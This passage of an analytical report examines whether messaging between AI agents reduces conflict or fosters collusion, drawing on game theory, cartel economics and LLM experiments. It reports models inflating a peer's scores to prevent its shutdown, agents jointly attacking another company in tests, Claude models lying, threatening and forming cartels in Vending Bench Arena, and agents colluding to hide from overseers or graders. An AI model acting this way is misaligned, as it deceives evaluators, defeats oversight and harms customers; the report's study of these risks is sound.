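Messages about what an agent intends to do have a further problem. In the Stag Hunt described earlier, a hare hunter got 2 whatever the other player did, so it gained nothing by luring anyone after the stag. In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann discussed a version in which it does gain. Farrell and Rabin tell it with rabbits:

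| Aumann's game | Column hunts stag | Column hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Row hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both players still do best by hunting the stag together, but a rabbit hunter now gets 8 if the other player hunts the stag and 7 if the other competes for rabbits. Hunting the stag is also riskier than before. If the partner hunts stag with probability *p*, hunting stag is worth 9*p* on average and hunting rabbits is worth 7 + *p*, so a player should hunt the stag only if *p* is at least 87.5%.

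Now Row says, "I will hunt stag." If Row means it, Row wants Column to believe it. If Row secretly plans to hunt rabbits, Row still wants Column to believe it, because that raises Row's payoff from 7 to 8. Aumann concluded that Column learns nothing from the statement, since Row would make it either way.

Farrell and Rabin describe two tests for a message. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to do what it says once the listener believed it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I will hunt stag" passes the first test and fails the second. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "I will cooperate" fails both.

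The two agents on the server are probably closer to Aumann's game than to the plain Stag Hunt. An agent that plans to revoke its rival's password would still want the rival to stop work and consult the company, so it would write "Let's both stop and ask."

Farrell and Rabin accept Aumann's logic but suspect, without proving it, that talk would do a good deal to get both players to hunt the stag. They suspect this partly because people start from the ordinary meaning of a sentence and seem to lie less than the theory predicts. They also point to price-fixing. A firm that invites its rival to cut output has the same incentive as Aumann's hunter, because it gains if the rival does so, whatever it plans to do itself. By Aumann's reasoning such invitations should be harmless, yet competition law does not treat them that way, and Farrell and Rabin think the experimental evidence generally supports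 the law.

An example shows how much honesty their reply requires. Suppose that before they talk, Column thinks Row is 70% likely to hunt stag, which is too low to risk hunting stag too. If two-thirds of players who plan to hunt rabbits would refuse to lie about it, hearing Row say "stag" raises the figure to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%, which is just enough. If only half would refuse, it rises to about 82%, and Column should still hunt rabbits. Talk can work in this game, but it depends on most players who plan to hunt rabbits refusing to lie.

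*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, an experiment with people, produced results closer to Aumann's view. Agreements to play an equilibrium were fragile when each player strictly preferred that the other make a particular choice, and informative messages did not always lead players to the equilibrium that was best for both.

### Promises that nobody can believe

The problems so far arise because one side knows something the other doesn't. Fearon's other explanation of war applies even when both sides are fully informed.

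Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. A war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and a war today settles who gets both prizes. B would win today with probability 0.7, but by tomorrow A will have grown much stronger and B's chance will be only 0.1. If B attacks today, it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3.

A can offer B at most the whole of today's prize. Tomorrow A could fight and expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it will concede no more than 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 to B, and B attacks.

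Both sides would prefer a bargain to this war, from which A expects only 0.5. If A gave B all of today's prize and 0.4 of tomorrow's, B would get 1.4 and A would get 0.6. But tomorrow A will get 0.6 by keeping its word and 0.8 by going to war, so B has no reason to rely on A's promise, even if A means it. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes a rising state in the same position. The state would like to guarantee its future restraint, but both sides know that the guarantee will be worthless once the state is dominant.

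Only a large shift in power has this effect. If B's chance tomorrow were above 0.2, A could offer enough to keep the peace. Powell (2006) traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power, including preventive wars, first strikes, and fights over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967.

On the server, the danger is that one agent will strike first. Suppose either agent would win with probability 0.8 if it did. Each can then expect 0.7 from a surprise attack, and a prize worth 1 can't be divided so that both agents get 0.7. Promising not to strike doesn't help, because the agent that makes the promise does better by breaking it.

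Using a lottery to award an indivisible prize runs into the same difficulty. Clifton observes that the loser has no reason to concede after the draw unless something binds it to the result. In the earlier example, the Rust agent had a 60% chance of winning the draw. If it loses, it gets nothing by honouring the result but still expects 0.5 from a fight.

Better information can even make conflict more likely. Suppose B doesn't know that its position is about to collapse, and expects a 0.7 chance of winning both today and tomorrow. It will accept 0.7 of today's prize. But if A honestly tells B how strong it is about to become, B will attack before that happens. In the server example, an agent could provoke such an attack by disclosing that it gets full administrator rights at noon.

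### Advanced AI systems

Clifton argues that, outside some unlikely cases, rational agents, including AGIs, end up in fights they would all rather have avoided only because they have private information they can't or won't disclose, can't commit to a settlement, or miscoordinate. Greater intelligence does not automatically remove any of these causes.

Large shifts in power may be common among AI systems. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects such shifts between AIs and humans because AI capabilities grow with data and computing power, can jump suddenly, and might eventually grow faster if AI systems improve themselves. The same bargaining problem arises between two AIs if one is improving much faster than the other.

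Disclosure may also be harder than the idea of mutual inspection suggests. Clifton imagines AI civilisations so complex that their willingness to fight depends on facts nobody can summarise. To find out how willing they are, another civilisation would have to run simulations of their behaviour that take a lot of computing power, and it might not be able to tell whether they had disclosed the right information.

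Miscoordination is the least familiar cause, and it most complicates the hope that better technology will solve the others. Suppose two equally strong agents can split a prize worth 1 evenly, and a fight would leave each with 0.4. Either can bind itself in advance to accept no less than 0.55. If only one does, it gets 0.55 and the other settles for 0.45. If both do, their demands exceed the prize and they fight.

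| | Column stays flexible | Column commits to 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row stays flexible** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.45, 0.55 |
| **Row commits to 0.55** | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Each agent should commit if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to. If both think so, both commit and both lose. They fight because both keep their commitments, even though neither has lied or broken a promise. A message could prevent the fight if one agent announced its commitment before the other had made one, but that gives each agent a reason to commit as early as possible, before it has learned much about the other.

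Clifton also considers agents for which fighting is not much of a loss. Training that rewards an agent for beating its opponents, rather than for doing well in absolute terms, could produce one that accepts a loss to inflict a bigger one on its rival. Such an agent may understand its rival perfectly, in which case there is no misunderstanding for communication to clear up.

### How a message can start a fight

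To show that talk does harm, critics need a case in which two sides would have stayed at peace without talking. The arguments so far don't provide one.

In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), Baliga and Sjöström show how talk can provoke conflict. They add a third party, a provocateur, to the arms-race model from their earlier paper. The provocateur knows A's cost of arming, but B does not. Everybody knows that the provocateur wants A to arm and B not to. Its only action is to send one public message before A and B choose whether to arm.

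The paper's motivating examples are Ariel Sharon's 2000 visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, which helped set off the Second Intifada, and the 2001 attack on the Indian Parliament by militants whom Pakistan's intelligence agency sponsored. On a server, the provocateur might be a third agent that has the same operator as the Rust agent, can read its logs, and would benefit if the Rust agent attacked.

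Suppose each player's cost of arming is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the gain from arming against an unarmed opponent is 0.2, and the loss from being caught unarmed is 0.6. A player that expects its opponent to arm with probability *q* should arm if its own cost is below 0.2 + 0.4*q*. Without the provocateur, the equilibrium threshold is one third, so each player arms a third of the time and neither arms in 44% of pairings.

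The provocateur speaks only when A is wavering and a provocation would make it arm, which with these numbers means that A's cost is between about 0.34 and 0.44. If A's cost is below that range, A will arm anyway, and if it is above it, A will stay unarmed whatever happens. In either case a provocation would only make B more aggressive, which the provocateur doesn't want, so it keeps quiet.

B can work this out too. When B hears the provocation, it infers that A is wavering and about to arm, so B arms unless its own cost is above 0.6, which makes it 60% likely to arm. Arming is then worthwhile for A at any cost up to 0.44, so the wavering A arms, as B expected. Without the message, it would have stayed unarmed.

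The provocateur's silence also does harm, because B learns from it that A is not a waverer. Waverers would have been peaceful if left alone, so ruling them out makes A look more dangerous. B's threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.35, and the chance that neither side arms is about 40% even when there is no provocation.

| Outcome | No provocateur | With provocateur |
|---|---|---|
| Neither arms | 44% | 36% |
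| One arms alone | 44% | 46% |
| Both arm | 11% | 18% |

Baliga and Sjöström prove that every type of A and B would be better off without the provocateur, including the most aggressive As, whose goals are much the same as the provocateur's. In their earlier model, messages helped because they singled out the tougher players, whereas the provocateur singles out the players who are easiest to frighten. Whether talk reduces or provokes conflict therefore depends on who is talking and what they reveal.

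The provocateur needs a public channel. A private message to A would achieve nothing, because A arms only out of fear of how B will react. An open message board lets the company watch, but it also lets a provocateur address both agents at once and lets each know that the other has seen the message, so it may not be safer than a private one.

A and B might try to calm things down afterwards. The provocation has revealed that A was only wavering, so there is a peaceful way to continue that suits both. But Aumann's objection applies again, because each player wants the other to stand down whatever it plans to do itself. Neither player can therefore infer the other's intentions from an appeal for calm.

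The result has limits. A and B can always ignore the provocateur, and if both do, the provocateur changes nothing. The one exception in the paper is a player that gains something by reacting aggressively, such as a leader who would otherwise look weak. If that gain is large enough, and some technical conditions hold, the peaceful outcome disappears. An AI agent whose evaluators penalise it for conceding would be in a similar position. The provocateur also has to know A well, since a badly judged provocation may alarm B without influencing A. It has no power in contests where aggression makes the other side back down. A second provocateur who knows B can make peace more likely, because what it reveals about B can reassure A.

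### Threats

Threats depend on communication more than most forms of hostility do. An agent can attack a rival by silently deleting its files, but to coerce the rival, it has to say what it wants and what will happen if the rival refuses.

Suppose AI system A has 0.6 of the computing time and system B has 0.4. A fight would be worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. A demands another 0.08 and threatens to fight if B refuses. Agreeing would leave B with 0.32, which is better than fighting, so B should agree if it believes A. But B knows that A would rather keep its 0.6 than fight for 0.5, so if A can only talk, B should ignore the threat.

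If A can bind itself to its threat, perhaps by starting a destructive script that only B's payment will stop, the threat becomes serious. A gains 0.08 if B pays and loses 0.1 if B refuses, so the threat is worth making whenever B is less than 44% likely to refuse, even though a refusal means a fight that neither side wants.

Making threats more believable can therefore increase fighting. If B doubts that the script is real and would refuse half the time, A doesn't make the threat and there is no fight. If A finds a more convincing way to bind itself and the chance of refusal drops to 30%, A makes the threat and there is a 30% chance of a fight. Clifton argues more generally that small improvements in the ability to commit could embolden agents to threaten more often and leave everyone with greater losses. Fights disappear only when B always gives in, and a good deal of hostility remains even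 then.

Making fights more destructive doesn't necessarily reduce conflict. Baliga and Sjöström (2016), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, model a challenge as a commitment to start a conflict unless the other side concedes. They found that players become more hawkish when conflict is more destructive, because challenges become more profitable. In the example above, if a fight reduced B's payoff by 0.3 instead of 0.1, B would expect only 0.1 from fighting, and A could demand nearly four times as much.

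### Why a harmful message has to be believed

Critics may seem to contradict themselves when they say that talk is empty and that it can provoke conflict, because empty talk couldn't provoke anyone.

Critics can't consistently claim that talk is always worthless and also dangerous, because a message that nobody believes changes nothing. A provocation works because the recipient draws a correct conclusion from it, and a threat works because the recipient thinks the sender might carry it out. An agent that never read its messages would be safe from both, but it could not agree to a truce either. Critics can still argue that the messages recipients have reason to believe are often not the ones that make peace.

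Farrell and Rabin's second test helps explain why. "I mean you no harm" fails it, because an attacker would say the same. The provocateur's message passes, because provoking B would only hurt the provocateur if A were not wavering. B can therefore believe the message even though it comes from a known troublemaker. An admission such as "I will be much stronger tomorrow" is believable for a similar reason, since an agent that expected to stay weak would gain nothing by inviting an attack. In these cases the alarming message is more credible than the reassuring one.

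## The case that communicating AIs will combine against others

Suppose the Rust agent and the TypeScript agent settle their dispute. They agree to run each version for half the day, to send their progress reports while their own version is running, and not to mention each other. The fighting stops and both agents report success, but the company has paid for two rewrites and its service changes language every twelve hours.

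People who worry about collusion expect it because ending a conflict and cheating a third party take much the same abilities. To keep a truce, agents must learn what each of them wants, agree on a plan and notice when someone breaks it. Members of a price cartel must do the same, and so must AI systems that cover for one another in front of an evaluator. Agents that get better at settling disputes may therefore fight each other less but do more harm to customers, evaluators or the public.

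AIs can combine against a third party only if they have something to gain together at its expense. They must also be able to agree on a plan, and to detect and punish members who deviate from it.

### A shared interest

Sellers in a market have a shared interest because they all earn more when prices are high. An AI system that checks another system's work may have no shared interest with that system. If its developer rewards it for every fault it finds, it loses reward by keeping quiet, and the other system may have nothing to offer in return.

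Several methods for making AI safe depend on this opposition of interests. Hammond and colleagues mention adversarial training, in which developers train a system on inputs chosen to make it fail, and oversight schemes in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. But rewarding a system for finding faults doesn't guarantee that it has no other goals. Hammond and colleagues note that AIs could also collude because they already have compatible goals that people don't share.

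Some models protect other models without any obvious reward. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports this behaviour in every model tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models inflated a weaker model's scores to keep it above the threshold for shutdown, although the prompt did not mention protecting peers. A model that does this alone is not yet colluding, because it hasn't made a bargain. But if models that evaluate other models tend to protect them without reward, the models being evaluated don't need to offer anything in return.

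### What holds a cartel together

Suppose *n* sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make, and every customer buys from the cheapest. If all the sellers charge the most that customers will pay, they earn a total profit of *P* per round and each gets *P*/*n*. A seller that undercuts the others by a penny takes almost all of *P* for one round. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody earns anything afterwards.

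As before, let *d* be the probability of another round. Economists call *d* the discount factor, and it can also allow for impatience. A seller that keeps to the agreement can expect *P*/*n* in every round, for a total of *P*/(*n*(1 − *d*)), while a defector gets a total of *P*. Collusion is therefore worthwhile if *d* is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 2/3 for three sellers and 7/8 for eight. Each extra seller makes this condition harder to meet, because it reduces each seller's share under the agreement without reducing what a defector gets.

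AI agents may meet this condition easily because they can change prices often. Suppose there is a 20% chance each day that the market closes for good. If sellers set prices daily, *d* is 0.8 and a cartel can have at most five members. If they set prices hourly, *d* is about 0.99 and the limit is 108 members.

This assumes that the other sellers notice a price cut at once. If they take *k* rounds to notice, the condition becomes *d*<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. With three sellers and a five-round delay, *d* must be at least 0.92 instead of 0.67.

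This calculation doesn't include messages. A seller that has promised to keep its price up gains just as much by undercutting as one that has promised nothing, which is the critics' usual objection to cheap talk. But the condition shows only that a cartel can last, not that sellers will form one. When it holds, they can sustain almost any price between cost and the maximum, and competing at cost remains an equilibrium too. Talking can help them choose a price and work out whether a price cut was a mistake or a betrayal.

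Talk can be more useful to colluding sellers when they can't see each other's prices. Awaya and Krishna's *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* (2019) studies players who receive only private, imperfect signals of what the others have done. Under some conditions, cheap talk lets these players reach nearly efficient outcomes that they could not reach without it.

### What people do when they can talk

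Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, had 168 students run markets of this kind. In each round, sellers in groups of two, four, six or eight each chose a price from 0 to 100, and the cheapest seller served all 300 simulated customers. Most groups played one phase without communicating and then a second with a minute of typed chat before every round. Each phase lasted at least 20 rounds, after which there was a 5/6 chance of continuing after each round.

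| Sellers | Lowest *d* at which collusion pays | Average selling price without chat | Average selling price with chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

The groups of four are the most informative. At a *d* of 5/6, they could in theory have kept prices high silently, but their prices fell almost to zero and rose only once they could chat. They had enough incentive to collude but no way to agree on it. Pairs gained less from talking because they already charged fairly high prices in silence. *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) suggests that firms may not bother to form a cartel where silent coordination is easy.

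The groups of eight should have failed even with chat, because 5/6 is below the 7/8 they needed. Their average price of 55 suggests that talking also affected people in ways the cartel condition leaves out, as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the effect was wearing off, and their average was about 39 by the last five rounds. One group of eight held the price at 100 for twelve rounds before a seller undercut it. The others threatened a price war and then forgave that seller, but sellers undercut the price again in each of the next three rounds and the cartel never recovered.

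Other groups repaired their agreements. In 19 cases, undercutting brought an agreed price of 100 down to 99, and in eight of them the group stopped it from falling further in the next round. Some sellers that had undercut the others apologised and offered them a turn at the lower price. The same skill would help two agents on a server keep a misunderstanding from turning into sabotage. Customers, however, benefit from price wars, so they lose out when sellers can repair their agreements.

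Six more groups of four played the phases in reverse order, with the chat first, and kept their average price at 67 after losing it. Groups that had never talked averaged 6. Practice doesn't explain the gap, because groups that played both phases in silence still averaged less than 6 in the second phase. With so few groups, the result is only borderline significant (*p* = 0.055). But if it holds for AI agents, a company that closes a private channel may not end the collusion that began there.

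### Threats and forgiveness

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, tested which messages make collusion work by having 346 students play a two-stage game in pairs, with new partners after each game. Each player in a pair chose a Low, Medium or High price in each stage. In the first stage, both players earned 60 if they both chose High, but one who undercut a High price with Medium earned 114. Players could reward or punish each other in the second stage, which paid each of them 120 if both chose High, 90 if both chose Medium and 30 if both chose Low.

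Two players who choose High throughout get 180 each. A player who cheats in the first stage gets 114 + 30 = 144 if both then choose Low, but 114 + 90 = 204 if both choose Medium, so only the threat of Low gives players a reason not to cheat.

After ten games without communication, only 4% of players chose High in the first stage. Cooper and Kühn then let some players send fixed messages that proposed prices for the first stage and a response to cheating. Collusion rose but then collapsed again, and only 12% chose High in the final game. Of these players' explicit threats, 90% were to choose Medium, which was too weak to deter cheating. Among players who could chat freely before the first stage, 72% chose High in the final game, and all their explicit threats were to choose Low.

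In the free-chat version, receiving an explicit threat reduced a player's chance of cheating by an estimated 26 percentage points. Players who sent a threat were 40 points less likely to cheat, but sending it may not have changed their behaviour, since they may have planned both the message and the price in advance. Players who promised to be trustworthy also cheated less, but receiving such a promise had no significant effect on the other player. Andres, an economist at the University of Potsdam, reports that in another cartel experiment, communication raised prices only when it was very explicit about how the cartel would behave. It had no effect on prices when participants expressly distanced themselves from the cartel.

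If threats of punishment hold a cartel together, a chance to talk after someone cheats should weaken it. Punishing the cheater also costs the victim money, so both sides gain by forgiving the offence and going back to high prices. A seller that expects forgiveness has little reason not to cheat. McCutcheon (1997), in *Do Meetings in Smoke-Filled Rooms Facilitate Collusion?*, concludes that a law that makes meetings somewhat costly may help firms collude.

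Cooper and Kühn tested this by letting some pairs chat again between the two stages. These pairs colluded more than any others, although theory predicted that their collusion would disappear. They did tend to forgive cheating, and 64% of pairs went back to High after one player had cheated and either player suggested returning to it. But 73% of the victims also told the cheat off.

Cooper and Kühn think that most players kept their agreements to avoid being scolded. Of the 76 players in this version, 56 were never scolded, and those 56 cheated on 2% of their agreements. The other 20 cheated on about half of theirs, and scolding did not make them stop. If AI agents are more like those 20, easy renegotiation could weaken their cartels, as McCutcheon's argument implies.

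Real cartels have also survived some cheating. In *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*, Genesove and Mullin studied detailed notes from an American sugar-refining cartel's weekly meetings. The refiners used the meetings to interpret their agreement, decide whether a member had cheated, and avoid mistaking innocent actions for cheating. Members did cheat, but the others retaliated only to a limited extent.

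### Training against one failure can cause another

Developers want to train agents to settle disputes without training them to collude. Anderson thinks this will be difficult because every way of training groups of agents has its own hazards.

Developers already train agents to take orders from another agent that divides up a large task. OpenAI believes this training is partly why its agents deferred to one another in July 2026, when they attacked another company together during tests that should have kept the agents apart. Limits on message length may also push agents towards shorthand that people can't read.

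Developers could instead reward each agent for its own contribution to a shared task. Anderson expects such agents to claim credit for other agents' work, leave the hard parts to someone else, and hide their methods so that nobody can copy them.

Competitive training may teach agents to exploit each other. In Vending Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents run competing businesses, some Claude models lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels. Training agents to resist exploitation may also make them resist people's attempts to change their goals.

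In the vending results, the same models both threatened rivals and joined cartels, which suggests that conflict and collusion don't simply trade off against each other. The results also suggest that developers can avoid some of these hazards. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to its business-specific training and its training against hostile agents, and it disappeared when the company left both out for Claude Opus 4.8. But companies still want agents that other agents can't cheat, so they have a reason to keep looking for training of this kind.

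Adding an AI grader that penalises collusion may not solve the problem. Anderson warns that if collusion still earns high rewards, agents will be under pressure to hide it better, or even to collude against the grader. The grader also has to distinguish good agreements from bad ones. Two agents that agree to take turns with a processor may be sharing it sensibly or delaying work that a customer has paid for, and their messages could look the same.

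### Why a bloc might break up

The main reply is that collusion is fragile, because each member can gain by betraying the others. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists conditions that help it last: few members, repeated dealings between them, the ability to see what the others do, the ability to punish cheats, barriers to new competitors, and weak outside monitoring.

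A regulator or company can remove some of these conditions. Sealed bids, for example, let a cartel member undercut the others and win the contract before they notice. A regulator or company can also reward members for confessing. The European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016 for running a cartel, but it gave MAN, which had revealed the cartel, full immunity from a fine of about €1.2 billion. Idowu and colleagues propose similar rewards for the first AI agent to report a collusive plan.

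Suppose three AI sellers in a cartel split a profit of 300 equally each round, and there is a 99% chance of another round each time. Staying in the cartel is worth 100/(1 − 0.99) = 10,000 to each. A seller that undercuts the others and reports them gets 300 plus the reward, so the reward must exceed 9,700 to make reporting more profitable. If each seller thinks there is a 10% chance each round that one of the others will report first, the chance that the cartel survives each round falls to about 89%. Staying is then worth only about 917, and a reward of just over 617 is enough, even without a fine for those who stay silent. Offering a reward can therefore break up a cartel partly by making its members distrust each other.

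An informer may also need protection from the rest of the group. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes a system in which an agent reports collusion from an anonymous address, pays a deposit and submits encrypted evidence. If the evidence is valid, a program pays the reward, and neither the other agents nor the system's manager learns who sent the report.

The record of human cartels only partly supports the claim that collusion is fragile. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews a wide range of studies and concludes that many cartels survive. It notes that many economists had expected the temptation to cheat to undermine them.

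AI agents could also be harder to turn against each other than companies are. Fines and bans work only if the offender can't escape them, and Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can copy or slightly alter a banned agent and redeploy it under a new name. Rewards work only if an agent wants something for itself that the group can't give it. Two copies of a model that care only about the same outcome would gain nothing by informing on each other, and AIs that had merged their goals would have no separate members who could defect.

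Even copies with competing goals might stay loyal to each other without any threat of punishment. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument that an agent facing a close copy of itself should expect the copy to choose as it does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose an agent thinks the copy will match its choice with probability *r*, whatever that choice is. The average payoff is then 3*r* if the agent cooperates and 5 − 4*r* if it defects. On this reasoning, the agent should cooperate if *r* is above 5/7, or about 71%, even in a single round. Many theorists reject the argument because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's, and defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does.

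The reply is therefore strongest for agents that have different developers and really compete. Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent in the July 2026 attack tried to report or stop the others. But those agents all came from one company, and the ones that found the shared message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat on their task.

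## Whether a message channel makes AI agents cooperate more

Researchers can test these arguments by having AI agents play the same game with and without messages. People who think communication prevents conflict expect messages to increase cooperation wherever agents can gain by agreeing. Critics also expect an increase in the plain Stag Hunt, where a player who plans to hunt hare gains nothing by persuading the other to hunt stag. They expect a much smaller increase in Aumann's version, where that player does gain, and none in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. But most experiments repeat the game, and a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can work like a Stag Hunt, so more cooperation there doesn't refute the critics.

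People who worry about collusion also expect communication to make AI agents cooperate more with each other. These games include no customer or evaluator for the agents to cheat, so they don't test whether such cooperation would be good for anyone else.

### Sharing a lake and hunting a stag

An early comparison, *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), used GovSim, the test with shared fisheries, pastures and pollution limits mentioned earlier. In the fishery, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, see what everyone took, and then discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely.

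Piatti and colleagues removed discussion between agents for the four models that had kept a resource from collapsing in more than a tenth of their runs. Without discussion, agents overused the resource by 22%, measured by how often an agent took more than the sustainable amount. When agents could talk, they agreed in most conversations on limits at or below that amount.

The discussions may have helped models calculate a sustainable catch as much as they helped them trust each other. When asked to choose a catch on their own, with no group involved, even the best models chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. Discussion also didn't help weaker models, most of which used up the resource within two months.

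A one-word message can be enough to get language models to cooperate in a plain Stag Hunt. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four models play together. Each earned 10 points if all four hunted the stag. A model that hunted a hare got 3 points whatever the others did, and one that hunted the stag got nothing if any other model hunted a hare. A player should therefore hunt the stag only if it is at least 30% sure that all three others will, or about 67% sure of each if they decide independently.

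In groups of four different models, cooperation rose from 0% without messages to 96.7% when each player could broadcast one word before choosing. In groups with two pairs of models from the same family, it rose from 52.2% to 100%. Players quickly settled on the word "stag", which accounted for 73% of messages in cooperative rounds. Words such as "together" worked less well because they didn't name an action.

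This was a pilot study, and the paper doesn't report the number of games. The channel also wasn't the only difference between the two versions, because the prompt for the messaging stage included an instruction to send a word that would help the players coordinate. Players in the silent version got no such hint. The effect is so large that the hint probably doesn't explain all of it, but the exact figures deserve little weight. Both sides of the debate would have predicted the direction of the effect in a plain Stag Hunt.

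### Four games and four small models

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran a much larger comparison that included games with sharper conflicts of interest. They used Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2, in versions with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards.

Two of their four games, Snowdrift and Harmony, are new to this report. In Snowdrift, two drivers are stuck in the snow. Each would like the other to do the shovelling, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. In Harmony, cooperating is best whatever the other player does. The table shows one player's payoffs in each game and the share of rounds in which both players cooperated.

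| Game | Both cooperate | I cooperate, other defects | I defect, other cooperates | Both defect | Joint cooperation in silence | Joint cooperation with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 42% | 72% |
| Snowdrift | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 48% | 75% |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 56% | 83% |
| Harmony | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 58% | 83% |

Each pair consisted of two copies of one model and played ten rounds without knowing when the game would end. In half the pairs, each agent wrote one short sentence before every round, without first seeing the other's. Agents were told in their prompts that messages were not binding and should be read critically. The prompts also framed each game in six ways: as a neutral exercise, or as an interaction between firms, companies negotiating environmental policy, friends, colleagues or nations. The experiment had 100 pairs for every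 combination of model, game and framing, both with and without messages, for a total of 19,200 pairs.

The study's main measure was how often an agent switched actions from one round to the next. Messages reduced switching from 63.8% to 18.9% on average. They clearly reduced it in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, and clearly increased it in five. All five increases involved Falcon or Gemma and occurred when the prompt described the players as friends or colleagues.

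Less switching doesn't necessarily mean less conflict. Agents that sabotage each other in every round score as perfectly steady because they never switch, while agents that take turns using a server score as perfectly unsteady because they switch every time. In Snowdrift, taking turns earns each player (5 + 1)/2 = 3 on average, the same as constant cooperation.

Joint cooperation rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game, which is better evidence that talk helped. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection fell from 25% of rounds to 8%, and rounds in which one player defected while the other cooperated fell from 33% to 20%. Average payoffs rose in all four games.

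The Harmony result makes it less clear why messages increased cooperation. A player in Harmony should cooperate even if it expects the other to defect, so it doesn't need trust, promises or information about the other's plans. Yet without messages, both players cooperated in only 58% of rounds, and messages raised that figure nearly as much as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Much of the failure to cooperate that messages corrected was therefore not caused by a conflict of interest.

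Most of the change came from two models, Qwen and Granite. Without messages, 92% of Qwen agents and 83% of Granite agents changed their action after every round, often with both players moving together from cooperation to defection and back. Lorè and colleagues suggest that these models may tend to avoid repeating their last answer, but did not test this. Messages reduced switching by 83 percentage points in Qwen and 74 in Granite, but by only 15 in Gemma and 8 in Falcon.

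To test whether the messages' content mattered, the researchers replayed recorded games and changed only the text just before a decision. In Qwen, the partner's real message made switching 13 points less likely than no message did. Unrelated sentences, such as a statement that the sky is blue, made it 7 points less likely. When the prompt presented those unrelated sentences as a message from the partner, switching became 8 points more likely. So Qwen responded to what its partner wrote, but some of the steadying effect came from having any extra text. In Granite, the latest message made almost no difference, which suggests that Granite's large improvement built up over several rounds or came from writing its own messages.

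### Why talk helped in Aumann's version of the Stag Hunt

Messages raised joint stag hunting by 27 percentage points in this experiment, even though its Stag Hunt meets Aumann's condition, under which promises to hunt the stag should carry no information. The game meets the condition because a player that defects gets 3 if its partner hunts the stag and only 1 if the partner doesn't.

This is weaker evidence against Aumann than it looks, because the stag was a fairly safe choice. If the partner hunts it with probability *p*, hunting the stag is worth 5*p* and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. The stag is therefore at least as good whenever *p* is one third or more, whereas the threshold in Aumann's game was 87.5%. Silent players chose the stag 71% of the time, so on average a player already had good reason to choose it too, even if a message told them nothing about what their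 partner would do.

The results for individual models fit this explanation. With messages, Qwen's share of stag choices rose from 48% to 92% and Granite's from 57% to 86%, mostly because the two models stopped alternating. Falcon and Gemma already chose the stag about nine times in ten, and messages hardly changed that.

The prompt also told agents not to disclose which action they would choose. Agents that obeyed could write about working together, but they couldn't send the message that Aumann analysed, "I will hunt stag." The agents played ten rounds, so one that deceived its partner in one round had to play with that partner again in the next.

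The agents' response to a message did depend on the partner's past behaviour. In another replay test, Lorè and colleagues compared a message about mutual benefit with one in which the partner said it would put its own score first. The selfish message made Gemma 12 percentage points more likely to switch than the friendly one did if the partner had just cooperated, but 24 points less likely if the partner had just defected. A better test of Aumann's argument would be a single-round game in which choosing stag is much riskier and players can say what they plan to do.

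### Experiments in which messages did not help

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, found that exchanging messages did not consistently make agents more cooperative. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, and told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4o generally cooperated slightly less with messages in all three languages. Llama cooperated more with messages in Arabic and in most of the English games, but less in Vietnamese.

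The researchers also used a game called the Battle of the Sexes. Two players each choose one of two options and earn nothing unless their choices match. If they match on the first option, one player gets 10 and the other gets 7, and on the second option the payoffs are reversed. Talk should help here, because if a player lies about its choice and its partner believes it, both earn nothing. But GPT-4o did worse with messages. Over ten rounds without them, its pairs went from almost never matching to matching fairly often, while pairs that could talk improved only a little.

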